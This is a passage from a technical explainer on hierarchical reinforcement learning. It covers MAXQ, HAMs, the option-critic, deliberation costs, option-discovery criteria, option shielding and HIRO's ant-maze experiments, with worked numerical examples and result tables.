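This is the semi-MDP value equation again, with $V(a,s)$ as the reward for the choice. If $a$ is itself a subtask, $V(a,s)$ splits in the same way, and so on down to a primitive action, whose value is its expected one-step reward. The agent therefore needs to store only the completion functions and the values of the primitive actions.

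In Dietterich's example, the taxi is one move south of the red square, where the passenger is waiting to go to blue, seven moves from red. The best plan takes one move, a pickup, seven more moves and a putdown. These ten actions cost 10 and the delivery earns 20, so the state is worth 10. MAXQ builds the same number from four stored values:

$$V(\text{North}) + C(\text{Navigate}, \text{North}) + C(\text{Get}, \text{Navigate}) + C(\text{Root}, \text{Get}) = -1 + 0 - 1 + 12 = 10.$$

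The move north gives a reward of −1 and completes Navigate, so nothing remains to be done in that subtask. Finishing Get then takes one pickup, which gives another −1. Finishing Root takes eight more actions at −1 each and earns 20, for a total of 12. If the delivery took four moves instead of seven, only this last value would change, from 12 to 15.

### What each subtask can ignore

The problem has 500 states, one for each combination of 25 taxi positions, five passenger locations (the four marked squares and the taxi) and four destinations. Flat Q-learning, which has no subtasks, stores 3,000 values, one for each of six actions in each state. MAXQ needs 14,000 if every subtask distinguishes all 500 states, mostly because Navigate needs a value for each combination of state, move and target.

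However, most subtasks don't need the full state. When driving to red, the taxi should make the same moves whether or not it has a passenger. Leaving out irrelevant details like this is called state abstraction, and it reduces the total to 632 values.

| Part of the graph | Values with full states | Values with abstraction | What the remaining values depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six primitive actions | 3,000 | 8 | Whether a pickup or putdown is legal |
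| Navigate | 8,000 | 400 | Taxi position, target and move |
| Get | 1,000 | 104 | Passenger's location and, for the pickup, taxi position |
| Put | 1,000 | 104 | Destination and, for the putdown, taxi position |
| Root | 1,000 | 16 | Passenger's location and destination |

Root's row is so small because Get is what Dietterich calls a funnel. Wherever the taxi starts, Get ends with the taxi at the passenger's original location and the passenger on board. The expected reward for finishing Root after Get therefore depends only on the passenger's starting location and destination, with four possibilities for each. Root needs no values for Put, since finishing Put finishes the whole task.

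Funnels help much less with discounting. The completion value then includes the factor $\gamma^N$, and the number of steps $N$ that Get takes depends on where the taxi starts.

Some details that seem irrelevant to a subtask also affect its reward. Suppose the taxi has a fuel tank and gets a penalty of −20 if it runs dry. Navigate should not need the fuel level as an input, because Root chooses when to refuel. But the penalty arrives during a move, and the agent can't predict it from Navigate's stored values without the fuel level. In Dietterich's solution, the designer divides the reward by hand, assigning the penalty for each move to the move itself and the fuel penalty to Root.

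### Learning the subtasks together

The learning algorithm, MAXQ-Q, trains every level at once. Whenever a call to $a$ ends, the agent moves its estimate of $C(i,s,a)$ towards $\gamma^N V(i,s')$. To choose actions within a subtask, the agent uses a second completion function that includes the pseudo-reward. Higher levels use the completion function without it, so the designer's pseudo-rewards don't distort their estimates.

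Dietterich tested MAXQ-Q on a harder version of the task, in which each move goes sideways 20% of the time and the passenger has a 30% chance of changing destination just after the taxi sets off. With state abstraction, which lets subtasks ignore parts of the state, MAXQ-Q reached the best performance its hierarchy allows after about 40,000 steps, and flat Q-learning took roughly twice as long. Without abstraction, MAXQ-Q converged more slowly than flat Q-learning. In a 10-by-10 maze with changing goals, MAXQ-Q was again slower than flat Q-learning without abstraction and about three times as fast with it.

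### Recursive and hierarchical optimality

A policy is hierarchically optimal if no other policy that fits the hierarchy earns more reward. It is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks it calls. MAXQ-Q converges to a recursively optimal policy, which can earn less reward than a hierarchically optimal one.

Dietterich shows the difference with two rooms joined by an upper and a lower door. A robot in the left room has to reach a goal in the right room, and each move has a reward of -1. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. One subtask, Exit, ends when the robot leaves the left room by either door, and the pseudo-reward is 0 for both.

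When the robot is in a cell two moves from the lower door and four from the upper one, the best policy for Exit takes the lower door, for a total of $2 + 6 = 8$ moves. Taking the upper door would require $4 + 2 = 6$. The hierarchy permits that route, but the robot never learns it, because Exit is judged by itself and the upper door adds two moves to it.

Setting the pseudo-rewards to −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower one would fix this. But the designer would have to know those values in advance, and they change when the goal moves. An algorithm by Dean and Lin starts from guesses and improves them by repeatedly solving the whole problem, which is not always faster than solving it once without a hierarchy.

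The loss also has a benefit, because with equal pseudo-rewards Exit has one policy that the agent can reuse for every goal. To choose the right door every time, that policy would have to depend on the goal's location. Dietterich argues that, in general, a subtask is easier to learn and reuse if its policy doesn't depend on the task that called it, and that a policy that is optimal for the calling task may need the entire state.

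Mistakes in the finishing tests can do more damage. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the designer counts the right-room subtask as successful if the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most cells a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot learns to walk out, and Root sends it back and forth forever.

### Partial programs

Ronald Parr and Stuart Russell's hierarchies of abstract machines (HAMs), from 1997, let a designer specify behaviour more directly. A HAM is a set of small programs that can call one another. Each program determines the agent's actions except at certain choice points, where it lists alternatives and the agent learns which to take. The agent learns values only for combinations of a world state, a choice point and the set of programs waiting for others to finish.

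Dietterich describes Parr's HAM for a large maze of hallways and intersections with obstacles. The top program chooses a compass direction at each intersection. Lower programs then steer the robot out of the intersection and along the hallway. One moves forward until it meets a wall and then follows the wall sideways. Another backs up one step and tries to move five steps sideways. The robot learns which direction to take, when to use each manoeuvre and which side to try first.

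A HAM's learning algorithm converges to a hierarchically optimal policy because it treats all the choice points as one decision problem, so information about the goal reaches every program. For the same reason, HAM subtasks generally can't ignore parts of the state as MAXQ subtasks do. HAMs can also specify an amount of effort, such as five sideways steps, whereas a MAXQ subtask has to end with some change in the world.

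The maze suited HAMs well. Parr's method needed 4,300 stored values, compared with just under 17,000 for flat Q-learning and 52,043 for MAXQ, which could ignore almost none of the state information. MAXQ still learned about ten times as fast as flat Q-learning. Because its table was larger, the speedup probably came from the hierarchy ruling out many useless sequences of moves.

### When the hierarchy excludes the best policy

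The main objection to hand-made hierarchies is that they also rule out useful behaviour. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot whose fixed skill for opening doors may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. The taxi experiment shows a similar limit, because a taxi that runs every subtask to its end reacts too slowly when the passenger changes destination. Flat Q-learning took longer to learn but eventually did better.

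One remedy is to stop following the hierarchy strictly once the agent has learned its values. At each step, Dietterich's agent searches every path through the task graph and takes the primitive action at the end of the best one, which extends interruption to all levels. Liu and Jing's guarantee for deeper hierarchies doesn't cover the taxi, because Root can't call Navigate directly, but the taxi still reached optimal performance. The method helped less in the 10-by-10 maze, where the agent still needed about one more move per trip than flat Q-learning. The search can only choose among paths that the designer put in the graph.

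The change has to be gradual, because the agent has poor estimates for states it never visits while following the hierarchy. Dietterich first let the taxi take up to 500 steps before choosing again from the top, then reduced this limit by 10 each trial until the taxi chose at every step.

The other remedy is to keep the primitive actions available alongside the subtasks, as in the four rooms. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, tested this with language models playing NetHack, a dungeon game where a successful run takes tens of thousands of turns. They wrote 78 skills as Python programs, for tasks such as exploring, fighting and picking up armour. The model chooses a skill, and the program acts until it finishes, gets stuck, or detects a new enemy or an injury. The table gives averages over 14 models that had no training on the game. Progress is estimated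 from human games, and 100% is a win.

| Available actions | Progress | Deepest level reached | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive actions | 0.69% | 1.19 | $4.35 |
| Skills and primitive actions | 1.88% | 2.79 | $1.36 |
| Skills | 1.98% | 2.88 | $0.59 |

Skills cut the cost because the models made about a fifth as many decisions. Adding primitive actions to the skills kept most of the progress but more than doubled the cost.

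Cupiał and colleagues then trained two small models with reinforcement learning. Over the same number of updates, the average gain in dungeon level was 7.2 times as large with skills as with primitive actions, and 8.6 times as large with both skills and primitive actions. One skill can cover many game turns, so equal updates didn't mean equal experience, but skills also led when compared by training time. The models with skills alone finished at least as deep in the dungeon as those with both, so the limits of the skill library had not yet held them back. They were still far from winning, at around 4% progress, and the library might limit them later.

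The researchers tested the effect of gaps in the library by removing one family of skills at a time. Losing the exploration skills, which include using stairs, severely restricted a model that had only skills. Models that also had primitive actions generally lost less, though they did not always recover. In one game, a vault guard demanded that GPT-5 drop its gold, which no skill could do. The model tried unrelated menus and a useless call to the exploration skill before it used primitive actions to drop the gold and walk out. It then went back to exploring with skills.

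### Language models as designers

People wrote the NetHack skills, but language models increasingly write their own skills. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, describes an early case, Voyager, in which a model wrote JavaScript functions for Minecraft, stored them in a library and retrieved them by their descriptions. Code gives the same output for the same input, so ordinary software tests can check it. The survey lists quality control as a weakness of libraries that agents write for themselves.

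Robotics has moved in the same direction. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) contrasts SayCan, in which a language model chooses from a fixed set of pretrained skills, with Code as Policies, in which the model combines existing functions into a program and writes any that are missing. Some later systems test new skills before accepting them. Teach and Grow requires a skill to succeed from starting states held back for the test, and RAX tries each skill on the robot.

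In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), an agent builds its program from both a supplied library and code it writes itself. Each general skill in the library is a folder of scripts with a text file describing when the skill applies and how it can end. These correspond closely to an option's policy, initiation set and termination condition.

*Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) counts as skills not only code but also written instructions, workflow graphs and small trained additions to a model. Written instructions are flexible, but a model can skip a step. Fixed code cannot adapt to a new situation. *LACUNA* (2026) proposes a compromise that resembles a HAM. The programmer fixes a function's inputs and outputs, which a compiler checks, and can write some of its steps as ordinary code. A language model fills in the rest each time the function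 runs. In a HAM, the gaps are choices among listed alternatives, and the agent learns from reward which to choose.

A language model can also help decide which options are the same. In *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Qin and colleagues, 2026), the agent explores until one of a few designer-supplied facts changes, such as whether it has coffee. That change defines a new option, and the agent learns a policy for it. The language model receives the facts from before and after the change and gives the option a label, such as "coffee to office". If the library already has a reliable policy with that label, the agent reuses it instead of learning from scratch.

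In the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the language model gave the same label to moving from the right ladder to the middle one whether or not the player had a key. The same kind of abstraction lets Navigate ignore the passenger. Dietterich derived that abstraction from conditions on the rewards and transitions, while this one is based on the language model's judgement and measured success rates. In a simulated office, the system learned new delivery tasks faster than SORL, a version without the language model.

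The same system turns instructions such as "Do not touch the stone" into penalties, but the agent still has to break the rule to learn from the penalty. In Montezuma's Revenge, violations became more frequent over the first 700,000 samples and had stopped by 1.5 million.

### Shielding options for safety

Option shielding makes unsafe options less likely before the agent chooses one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, from November 2026, starts from a hand-written logic program that gives the probability that a single action is safe. The safety of an option is the expected product of these probabilities over its run:

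$$P(\text{safe} \mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \prod_{t=0}^{k-1} P(\text{safe} \mid s_t, a_t) \right].$$

An option made of ten steps that are each 95% safe is only about 60% safe, which checking each step separately would miss. The agent learns this product of the steps' safety from experience, much as it learns a value, so it needs no model of the environment. It then multiplies each option's probability of selection by its safety and rescales the results to sum to 1. If it would choose two options with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and their safety is 0.2 and 0.9, the new probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75.

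The experiments used a simulated city with four hand-written options, each of which drives to the next intersection in one direction. Half the episodes took place during school time, when pedestrians blocked the shortest route. On the larger map, a shielded agent that learned its safety estimates during training committed 87% fewer violations than the same agent without a shield. With estimates learned beforehand, it committed almost none. On the smaller map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous action, so braking late could fail. There, shielding options led to 75% fewer violations than shielding single actions, or 98% fewer with estimates learned beforehand.

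These results assume correct safety rules and noise-free sensors. The shield also compares options only with one another. If every option in a state were equally dangerous, rescaling would leave their probabilities unchanged, so the designer still has to supply at least one safe option.

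## The option-critic: learning options from reward alone

In the four rooms and the taxi task, a person wrote the options or at least decided where each one should end. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced an algorithm that removes this step. The option-critic learns every option's policy and stopping rule from the task's reward while it learns which option to choose, so the designer sets only the number of options.

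The option-critic adjusts all the options together by policy gradient to increase the expected return, without using subgoals. Most earlier methods for finding options first picked out states that looked like useful subgoals and then trained a policy to reach each one. Bacon and colleagues object that searching for subgoals scales badly, and that learning to reach them can, in the worst case, take as much work as solving the whole task.

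### The value of arriving with an option running

Each option $o$ has a policy $\pi_o(a \mid s)$ with parameters $\theta$ and a stopping probability $\beta_o(s)$ with parameters $\phi$. Both must vary smoothly with their parameters. Options have no initiation sets, so every option can start in any state.

The value of a state-option pair, $Q(s,o)$, is the expected return from running $o$ in $s$ and choosing options by $\mu$ afterwards. It is an average over the actions that the option might take:

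$$Q(s,o) = \sum_a \pi_o(a \mid s)\, Q_U(s,o,a), \qquad Q_U(s,o,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[ r + \gamma\, U(s',o) \right].$$

$Q_U$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ while $o$ is running, averaged over the possible rewards $r$ and next states $s'$. $U$ is the value on arrival from intra-option learning, with the value $V$ of following $\mu$ in place of the maximum:

$$U(s',o) = (1 - \beta_o(s'))\, Q(s',o) + \beta_o(s')\, V(s').$$

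Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state where continuing the current option is worth 4 and choosing an option again is worth 6. If the current option stops there with probability 0.25, reaching that state is worth $0.75 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 6 = 4.5$. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the action is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 4.5 = 5.05$.

### The two gradients

The first gradient improves the options' policies:

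$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{s,o} d(s,o) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_o(a \mid s)\, Q_U(s,o,a).$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, and $d(s,o)$ is the expected discounted number of times the agent is in $s$ with $o$ running. The formula is the ordinary policy gradient with state-option pairs in place of states. Following this gradient raises the probability, within each option, of actions that lead to a higher return.

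This return covers the whole task, including everything after the option stops. In Dietterich's two-room example, the robot learned to leave by the nearer door because its subtask counted only the moves up to the door. $Q_U$ would also count the longer walk from that door to the goal.

The second gradient changes when options stop. Rearranging the value on arrival gives $U = Q - \beta A$, where $A(s',o) = Q(s',o) - V(s')$ is the advantage of continuing over choosing again. The slope of $U$ with respect to $\beta$ is therefore $-A$. Adding up this effect over all arrivals gives

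$$\nabla_\phi J = -\sum_{s',o} d(s',o)\, \nabla_\phi \beta_o(s')\, A(s',o),$$

where $d$ now counts arrivals in $s'$ with $o$ still running. If continuing is worse than choosing again, $A$ is negative and the update makes stopping more likely. If continuing is better, the update makes stopping less likely. In the example above, $A$ is $4 - 6 = -2$, so raising the stopping probability by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the value of arriving.

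Bacon and colleagues point out that this is a gradual form of interruption, in which the agent learns to stop a poor option more often instead of stopping it at once.

The option-critic is named after actor-critic methods, in which a critic estimates values and an actor uses the estimates to adjust its behaviour. Its actor consists of the options and the policy over them. Its critic can learn by intra-option Q-learning, and learns faster than the options change so that its estimates stay up to date.

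### Four rooms and four Atari games

The first test used the four rooms with the goal in the east doorway. After 1,000 episodes, the goal moved to a random cell in the lower right room. Averaged over 350 runs, the option-critic recovered from the move faster than two agents without options, an actor-critic and SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. It had also learned the original task about as fast as they did, although it had to learn its options from scratch. When it had four or eight options, they were most likely to end near the doorways, where Sutton and colleagues had chosen by hand to end theirs.

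The Atari experiments showed that the method could work from pixels. A deep network with eight options played Asterix, Ms. Pacman, Seaquest and Zaxxon, using the same settings for all four games. It scored higher than the original DQN, a deep network trained by Q-learning on primitive actions, in every game except Ms. Pacman. In a separate run of Seaquest with two options, one option learned action sequences that moved the submarine up, and the other learned sequences that moved it down.

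These were early results against a 2013 baseline, and they depended on more than the game's reward. Because the options tended to get shorter during training, Bacon and colleagues added a constant of 0.01 to the advantage in the termination gradient. They also rewarded randomness in the options' policies, which otherwise soon became deterministic.

### Why the options shrink

An agent can reach the best possible return with primitive actions alone, so the reward does not favour options that last for many steps. By the interruption theorem, an agent with accurate values never lowers its expected return by reconsidering its choice of option, which suggests that options should not last. The termination gradient steadily makes them shorter.

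Suppose two options in a state are both truly worth 5, so it makes no difference which one runs. The critic's noisy estimates of them are each independently 5.02 or 4.98 with equal probability. Option 1 is running, and the agent always chooses the option with the higher estimate, so $V$ is the larger of the two estimates. The advantage of option 1 is then 0 when its estimate is higher or the two are equal. In the remaining quarter of cases it is $4.98 - 5.02 = -0.04$, which makes the average advantage −0.01.

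No estimate exceeds the maximum, so the advantage here is never positive and noise can only raise the probability of stopping. Suppose this probability is the sigmoid $\beta = 1/(1+e^{-\phi})$, whose slope is $\beta(1-\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.5$ and a step size of 1, the average update raises $\phi$ by $0.25 \times 0.01 = 0.0025$. After about 1,300 updates, $\beta$ reaches 0.9, and it keeps climbing towards 1. The same happens to option 2 when it is running. Choosing a random option 5% of the time would hardly help, because the average advantage would still be −0.0095.

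According to *The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019), options collapse to single steps partly because another option often looks better during training, sometimes only due to errors in the value estimates.

Options can also collapse in the opposite way, with one of them running nearly all the time. *Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces both failures to uneven training. An option that happens to find reward early gets chosen more often, receives more updates and improves further, while the others fall behind. The reward doesn't penalise this, because a single option can represent a complete policy for the task. Routers that choose among modules can collapse for similar reasons.

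An agent whose options have collapsed may still score well on its task, but it has to choose again at every step and has no lasting behaviours to explore with or reuse in another task.

### Charging for each switch

In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) argue that the return doesn't account for the computation needed to make decisions. They assume that following an option takes little computation and choosing a new one takes more, for instance because the agent has to plan. Each switch therefore incurs a deliberation cost $\eta$, and the agent maximises its return minus the total deliberation cost.

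Longer options spread the penalty $\eta$ over more steps. If an option continues with probability $\kappa$ at each step, its average penalty per step is $(1 - \gamma\kappa)\eta$. A one-step option has $\kappa = 0$, so its penalty is $\eta$ per step. With $\kappa = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty falls to $0.109\eta$ per step.

In the termination gradient, the cost appears as a margin on the advantage:

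$$\nabla_\phi J = -\sum_{s',o} d(s',o)\, \nabla_\phi \beta_o(s') \left( A(s',o) + \eta \right).$$

With $\eta = 0.02$ in the example, the average of $A + \eta$ is $-0.01 + 0.02 = 0.01$, so the update changes sign and lowers $\phi$ by 0.0025 at $\beta = 0.5$. After about 1,300 updates, the stopping probability is 0.1 instead of 0.9. An option can still stop when another option is sufficiently better. If the other option were worth 5.30, $A + \eta$ would be about −0.28, and the stopping probability would rise.

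Harb and colleagues tested two versions. One counts only the penalty for the immediate switch, which gives the same margin that Bacon and colleagues used. The other also subtracts the expected penalty for future switches from the values, so its advantage differs from the one above. Both ran on A3C, an actor-critic that trains many copies of an agent in parallel, on four Atari games for up to 80 million frames per game. The table shows the final scores for most settings.

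| Agent | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options, no deliberation cost | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| Immediate cost, η = 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| Immediate cost, η = 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| Immediate cost, η = 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |
| Immediate and future costs, η = 0.01 | 421 | 700 | 182 | 13,835 |
| Immediate and future costs, η = 0.02 | 285 | 6,800 | 383 | 13,970 |
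| Immediate and future costs, η = 0.025 | 777 | 8,700 | 414 | 13,630 |
| Immediate and future costs, η = 0.03 | 567 | 2,450 | 392 | 19,745 |
| A3C without options | 284 | 6,723 | 552 | 28,766 |

Without a deliberation cost, the stopping probability soon reached 100%, so every option lasted one step. Higher costs quickly lowered this probability. In Amidar, where the player moves along a grid of paths, an agent with a deliberation cost kept the same option along a path and stopped it at certain intersections, where the agent had to choose a direction.

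An immediate cost of 0.01 or 0.02 improved the score in all four games. Otherwise the results depend heavily on the setting. With future costs included, raising $\eta$ from 0.025 to 0.03 cut the Asterix score from 8,700 to 2,450, and a cost of 0.005, not shown in the table, gave a score of 0 in Hero. The comparison with A3C is only approximate because its published scores come from games with different starting positions, but it provides no evidence that options helped in Breakout or Hero.

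A suitable switching penalty also depends on the size of the rewards, since a margin of 0.02 has little effect when the options' values differ by hundreds. Harutyunyan and colleagues criticise the method for this sensitivity. The penalty also doesn't prevent one option from taking over, because an agent that never switches never incurs it. Still, the idea applies wherever switching uses substantial resources. Shen and Henderson, for example, use it to make a language model keep the same experts for longer, because changing them can mean waiting for weights to load from slower storage.

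Another approach is to use one stopping rule for options when collecting experience and a different one in the updates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2018 method by Harutyunyan and others that does this, so the agent explores with long, efficient options while learning the values of short, flexible ones. Liu and Jing's one-stage method later separated training from execution in much the same way.

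### Other criteria for a good option

A deliberation cost makes options last but doesn't determine what they should do. Researchers have proposed several criteria for choosing what options should do, most of which don't depend on a particular task's reward.

The oldest criterion is to end options at bottlenecks, states that lie between densely connected regions, as doorways do. *Temporal Abstraction in RL*, a set of lecture slides, lists this criterion alongside related ones such as states that the agent often visits on successful trajectories but not on others. In the four rooms, nearly every successful route passes through a doorway, while any given cell inside a room appears on only some of them. The criterion assumes that places which connect regions are also worth reaching. It offers little guidance in a space without narrow passages or when the goal is inside a room.

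Eigenoptions lead instead to places that are hard to reach by chance. Machado, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation*, start from the expected discounted number of visits to each state $s'$ after starting in $s$:

$$\Psi(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}[S_t = s'] \,\Big|\, S_0 = s \right].$$

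Two cells on opposite sides of a wall have very different rows in this table, even if they are close together on the map. Each eigenvector of $\Psi$ assigns a number $e(s)$ to every state, and its eigenoption receives an internal reward of $e(s') - e(s)$ for each move. The option stops when it can gain no more reward. For a random walk in a closed corridor of four cells, the first non-constant eigenvector has the values −0.65, −0.27, 0.27 and 0.65. The rewards for moving right are 0.38, 0.54 and 0.38, and the option stops in the last cell. Reversing the signs gives an option that runs to the other end. In the four rooms, the first two eigenoptions lead to opposite corners of the map.

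This criterion assumes that distant places are worth visiting, which makes sense for exploration when the agent doesn't yet know the task. But eigenoptions ignore the task's reward, so they can lead to places that don't matter for the task. There can also be twice as many eigenoptions as states, and Machado and colleagues say it is unclear how many to use. Covering options, a variant, address this by connecting the two most distant states, recalculating the distances with the new options included, and repeating. The agent receives their internal reward only at the target state, so they can be harder to learn.

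Diversity is a third criterion. Harutyunyan and colleagues measure it by how much the choice of option reveals about the final state $X$:

$$I(X; O) = H(X) - H(X \mid O),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the agent picks equally often among four options that always end in four different doorways, the final state has two bits of entropy before one knows the option and none afterwards, so the measure is two bits. If all four end in the same doorway, it is zero. The termination critic itself minimises only the second term, $H(X \mid O)$, so it favours options with predictable endings but would accept four identical ones. It trains the stopping rule on this objective and the policies on the task's reward, which avoids having to set a tradeoff between the two. However, it assumes that every option eventually stops, and there is no general way to guarantee that during learning.

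Maximising diversity relies on the assumption that behaviours which are easy to tell apart will also be useful. An agent could meet the criterion with four useless behaviours, such as walking into walls, provided that they ended in different places. The criterion also does not determine how long each behaviour should last. Li and colleagues note that some skill-learning methods keep one skill for a whole episode and others fix its length in advance.

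Interest functions deal with where an option applies, which the option-critic leaves out. Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues (2020), in *Options of Interest*, replace the initiation set with a learned number $I_o(s)$ that makes an option more or less likely in each state:

$$\mu_I(o \mid s) \propto I_o(s)\, \mu(o \mid s).$$

The multiplication and rescaling are the same as in option shielding, with interest in place of safety. Since $I_o$ is smooth, a policy gradient can train it. Wherever an option stops, the update raises $I_o$ for the options with the highest value in that state.

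In the four rooms, an agent with interest functions needed roughly 100 fewer steps to reach the goal than the option-critic, averaged over 70 runs. Its options specialised in different parts of the map, while the option-critic's options stopped everywhere. In a T-shaped maze, the agent with interest functions learned in almost half the time. Both comparisons gave interest functions an advantage, because Khetarpal and colleagues fixed the policy over options to choose uniformly at random, and only the interest functions could correct that policy.

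The tests of transfer are fairer, because the agents also learned the policy over options. In one, a simulated cheetah had to run forwards and then, after 150 iterations, backwards. PPO, a policy-gradient method without options, did best on the first task. After the change, the agent with interest functions adapted fastest and reached the highest score. One of its options still ran forwards and the other ran backwards, whereas both of the ordinary option-critic's options ended up running backwards.

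Interest functions are based on the assumption that each option suits some part of the state space. Khetarpal and colleagues tested agents with 16 options in a maze. Agents that could start only options above a threshold of interest learned faster at first, but restricting their choice this far left them with worse policies in the end. Interest functions also somewhat reduced both kinds of collapse, though they were not designed to.

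### Option discovery since 2025

None of these criteria has become standard. Klissarov and colleagues conclude in their 2025 survey that it is still unclear what makes a temporal structure good, or which problems benefit from finding one. They judge methods by their usefulness for exploration, credit assignment, transfer to new tasks and making behaviour easier for people to understand. An option that is good for one of these may be useless for another. Eigenoptions, for example, are better suited to exploration than to a task the agent already knows.

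The survey groups the methods by where the structure comes from. The option-critic, bottleneck methods and eigenoptions use the agent's own experience. Other methods extract skills from recorded data. Still others use a pretrained model to give feedback, write reward functions as code, or act as the policy. Researchers at Google have since looked for options inside a pretrained model.

Li and colleagues return to learning from reward and try to prevent collapse by changing the objective. Their algorithm, the Variational Markovian Option Critic (VMOC), maximises

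$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + f_t + H(\pi^A) + H(\pi^O) \right].$$

The two entropy terms reward randomness in the choice of action and in the choice of option, and $f_t$ is a mutual-information term that ties options to behaviour. The objective follows from treating control as inference, in which the agent approximates the distribution of successful trajectories. At every step, VMOC chooses an option given the state and the previous option, so an option lasts until the agent chooses a different one, and there is no separate stopping rule.

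Li and colleagues compared VMOC with six option-based methods and PPO on ten simulated movement tasks, with four options and ten runs each. VMOC did best on all but one, a relatively simple task with a double pendulum. Its lead was notable on two humanoid tasks, which have 376-dimensional states and 17-dimensional actions. Earlier studies had found no clear advantage for options over ordinary methods on single tasks like these.

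It isn't clear that the options produced the improvement. VMOC reuses stored experience, while PPO and several of the option-based methods need fresh data for every update. The comparison leaves out soft actor-critic, the method VMOC builds on, which also reuses experience but has no options. Including it would have separated the effect of the options from that of the training method. The entropy bonus also discourages one option from being chosen nearly all the time, but by itself it favours switching, because the choice of option is most random when it doesn't depend on the previous option.

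The same paper applies the idea to language models, where the options are hidden codes for steps of reasoning. A Llama model with one billion parameters learned six codes from worked examples. It scored 78.1% on a logical reasoning test, compared with 68.2% for the same model trained to write out its reasoning. On school mathematics problems, it scored 37.5%, while the model that wrote out its reasoning scored 60.8%. The experiment covered only the first, supervised stage of training, so it did not test whether reward could improve the codes or teach the model how long to use each one.

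## Ant mazes: testing why hierarchy helps

The option-critic trains options only on the task's reward, so they learn little until the agent starts doing well. In a goal-setting hierarchy, the upper level sets a subgoal, an intermediate target, and the lower level earns its own reward for approaching it. Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced this design in the early 1990s as feudal reinforcement learning, in which managers set tasks for workers. A worker earns its reward for completing a task even if that task does not help the agent as a whole, so only the manager has to learn which tasks are useful.

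*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to simulated robots with an algorithm called HIRO. The robot is a four-legged "ant" that moves by applying torques to its joints. To get through a maze, it has to learn both how to walk and where to go. An agent without a hierarchy made almost no progress on the paper's tasks, while HIRO did well on most of them, so the ant mazes are a good place to test what a hierarchy contributes.

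### Subgoals and outdated experience

HIRO's upper level picks a new subgoal every $c$ steps, with $c = 10$ in the main experiments. The subgoal $g_t$ is a desired change in the robot's position and posture, so the target is $s_t + g_t$. After each step, the lower level receives the negative of the remaining distance:

$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert.$$

The algorithm then changes the subgoal to $s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}$, which keeps the target in the same place. For example, if the ant is at position 2 on a line and the subgoal is +5, the target is 7. When the ant moves to 3, it gets a reward of −4 and the subgoal becomes +4.

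A single lower-level network takes the subgoal as an input, so the upper level can choose from a continuous range of targets instead of a short list of options. Every choice lasts the same number of steps, so the upper level can discount once per subgoal without favouring longer choices. In the corridor, the exponent in $\gamma^k$ prevented that error.

Both levels store past experience and reuse it many times, which greatly reduces the simulation they need. The lower level's records stay valid because a given torque in a given posture always has the same effect. But the effect of a subgoal depends on how well the lower level can walk, so the upper level's records go out of date as the ant improves. For example, if the upper level set a subgoal 5 units to the right and the untrained ant moved only 1 unit, that record is wrong once the trained ant can cover all 5.

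HIRO corrects such records by relabelling them. It keeps the states, actions and rewards but replaces the subgoal with one that would make the current lower level likely to take the recorded actions. Since the ant explores by adding Gaussian noise to its actions, the best replacement $\tilde g$ minimises

$$\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1} \lVert a_i - \mu_{lo}(s_i, \tilde g_i) \rVert^2,$$

where $\mu_{lo}$ is the current lower-level policy. HIRO compares ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change in state that actually occurred, and eight random subgoals near that change. In the example, it would probably pick a subgoal close to +1.

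Weighting each old record by how much more or less likely its actions are under the current policy would give an unbiased correction. But each weight is a product of ten ratios, so it is about 58 if every ratio is 1.5 and about 0.017 if every ratio is 2/3. Nachum and colleagues found that the weighted estimates varied too much to work well.

HIRO was tested on three navigation tasks. In Ant Maze, the ant has to follow a U-shaped corridor. In Ant Push, it has to move a block aside, and walking straight ahead would jam the block in its path. In Ant Fall, it has to push a block into a chasm and walk across. The best policies that HIRO found within 10 million steps succeeded 99%, 92% and 66% of the time, respectively, averaged over ten runs. An approximation of FeUdal Networks, a 2017 system that sets subgoals in a learned representation, scored 0% on all three. It was built from that system's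 main ideas because the original code was not available. No version of the option-critic performed reasonably either, probably because its options had to learn to walk from the task's reward alone.

HIRO often did quite well without relabelling, although relabelling helped significantly on Ant Push and Ant Fall. In a simpler task, where the ant collects apples and avoids bombs, HIRO did worse than an agent that trained the lower level first and then froze it. Relabelling therefore doesn't fully solve the problem of outdated data. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared ways of relabelling in the U-shaped maze. HIRO's method outperformed hindsight relabelling, which treats a state the ant reached as though it had been the subgoal.

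### Separating training from exploration

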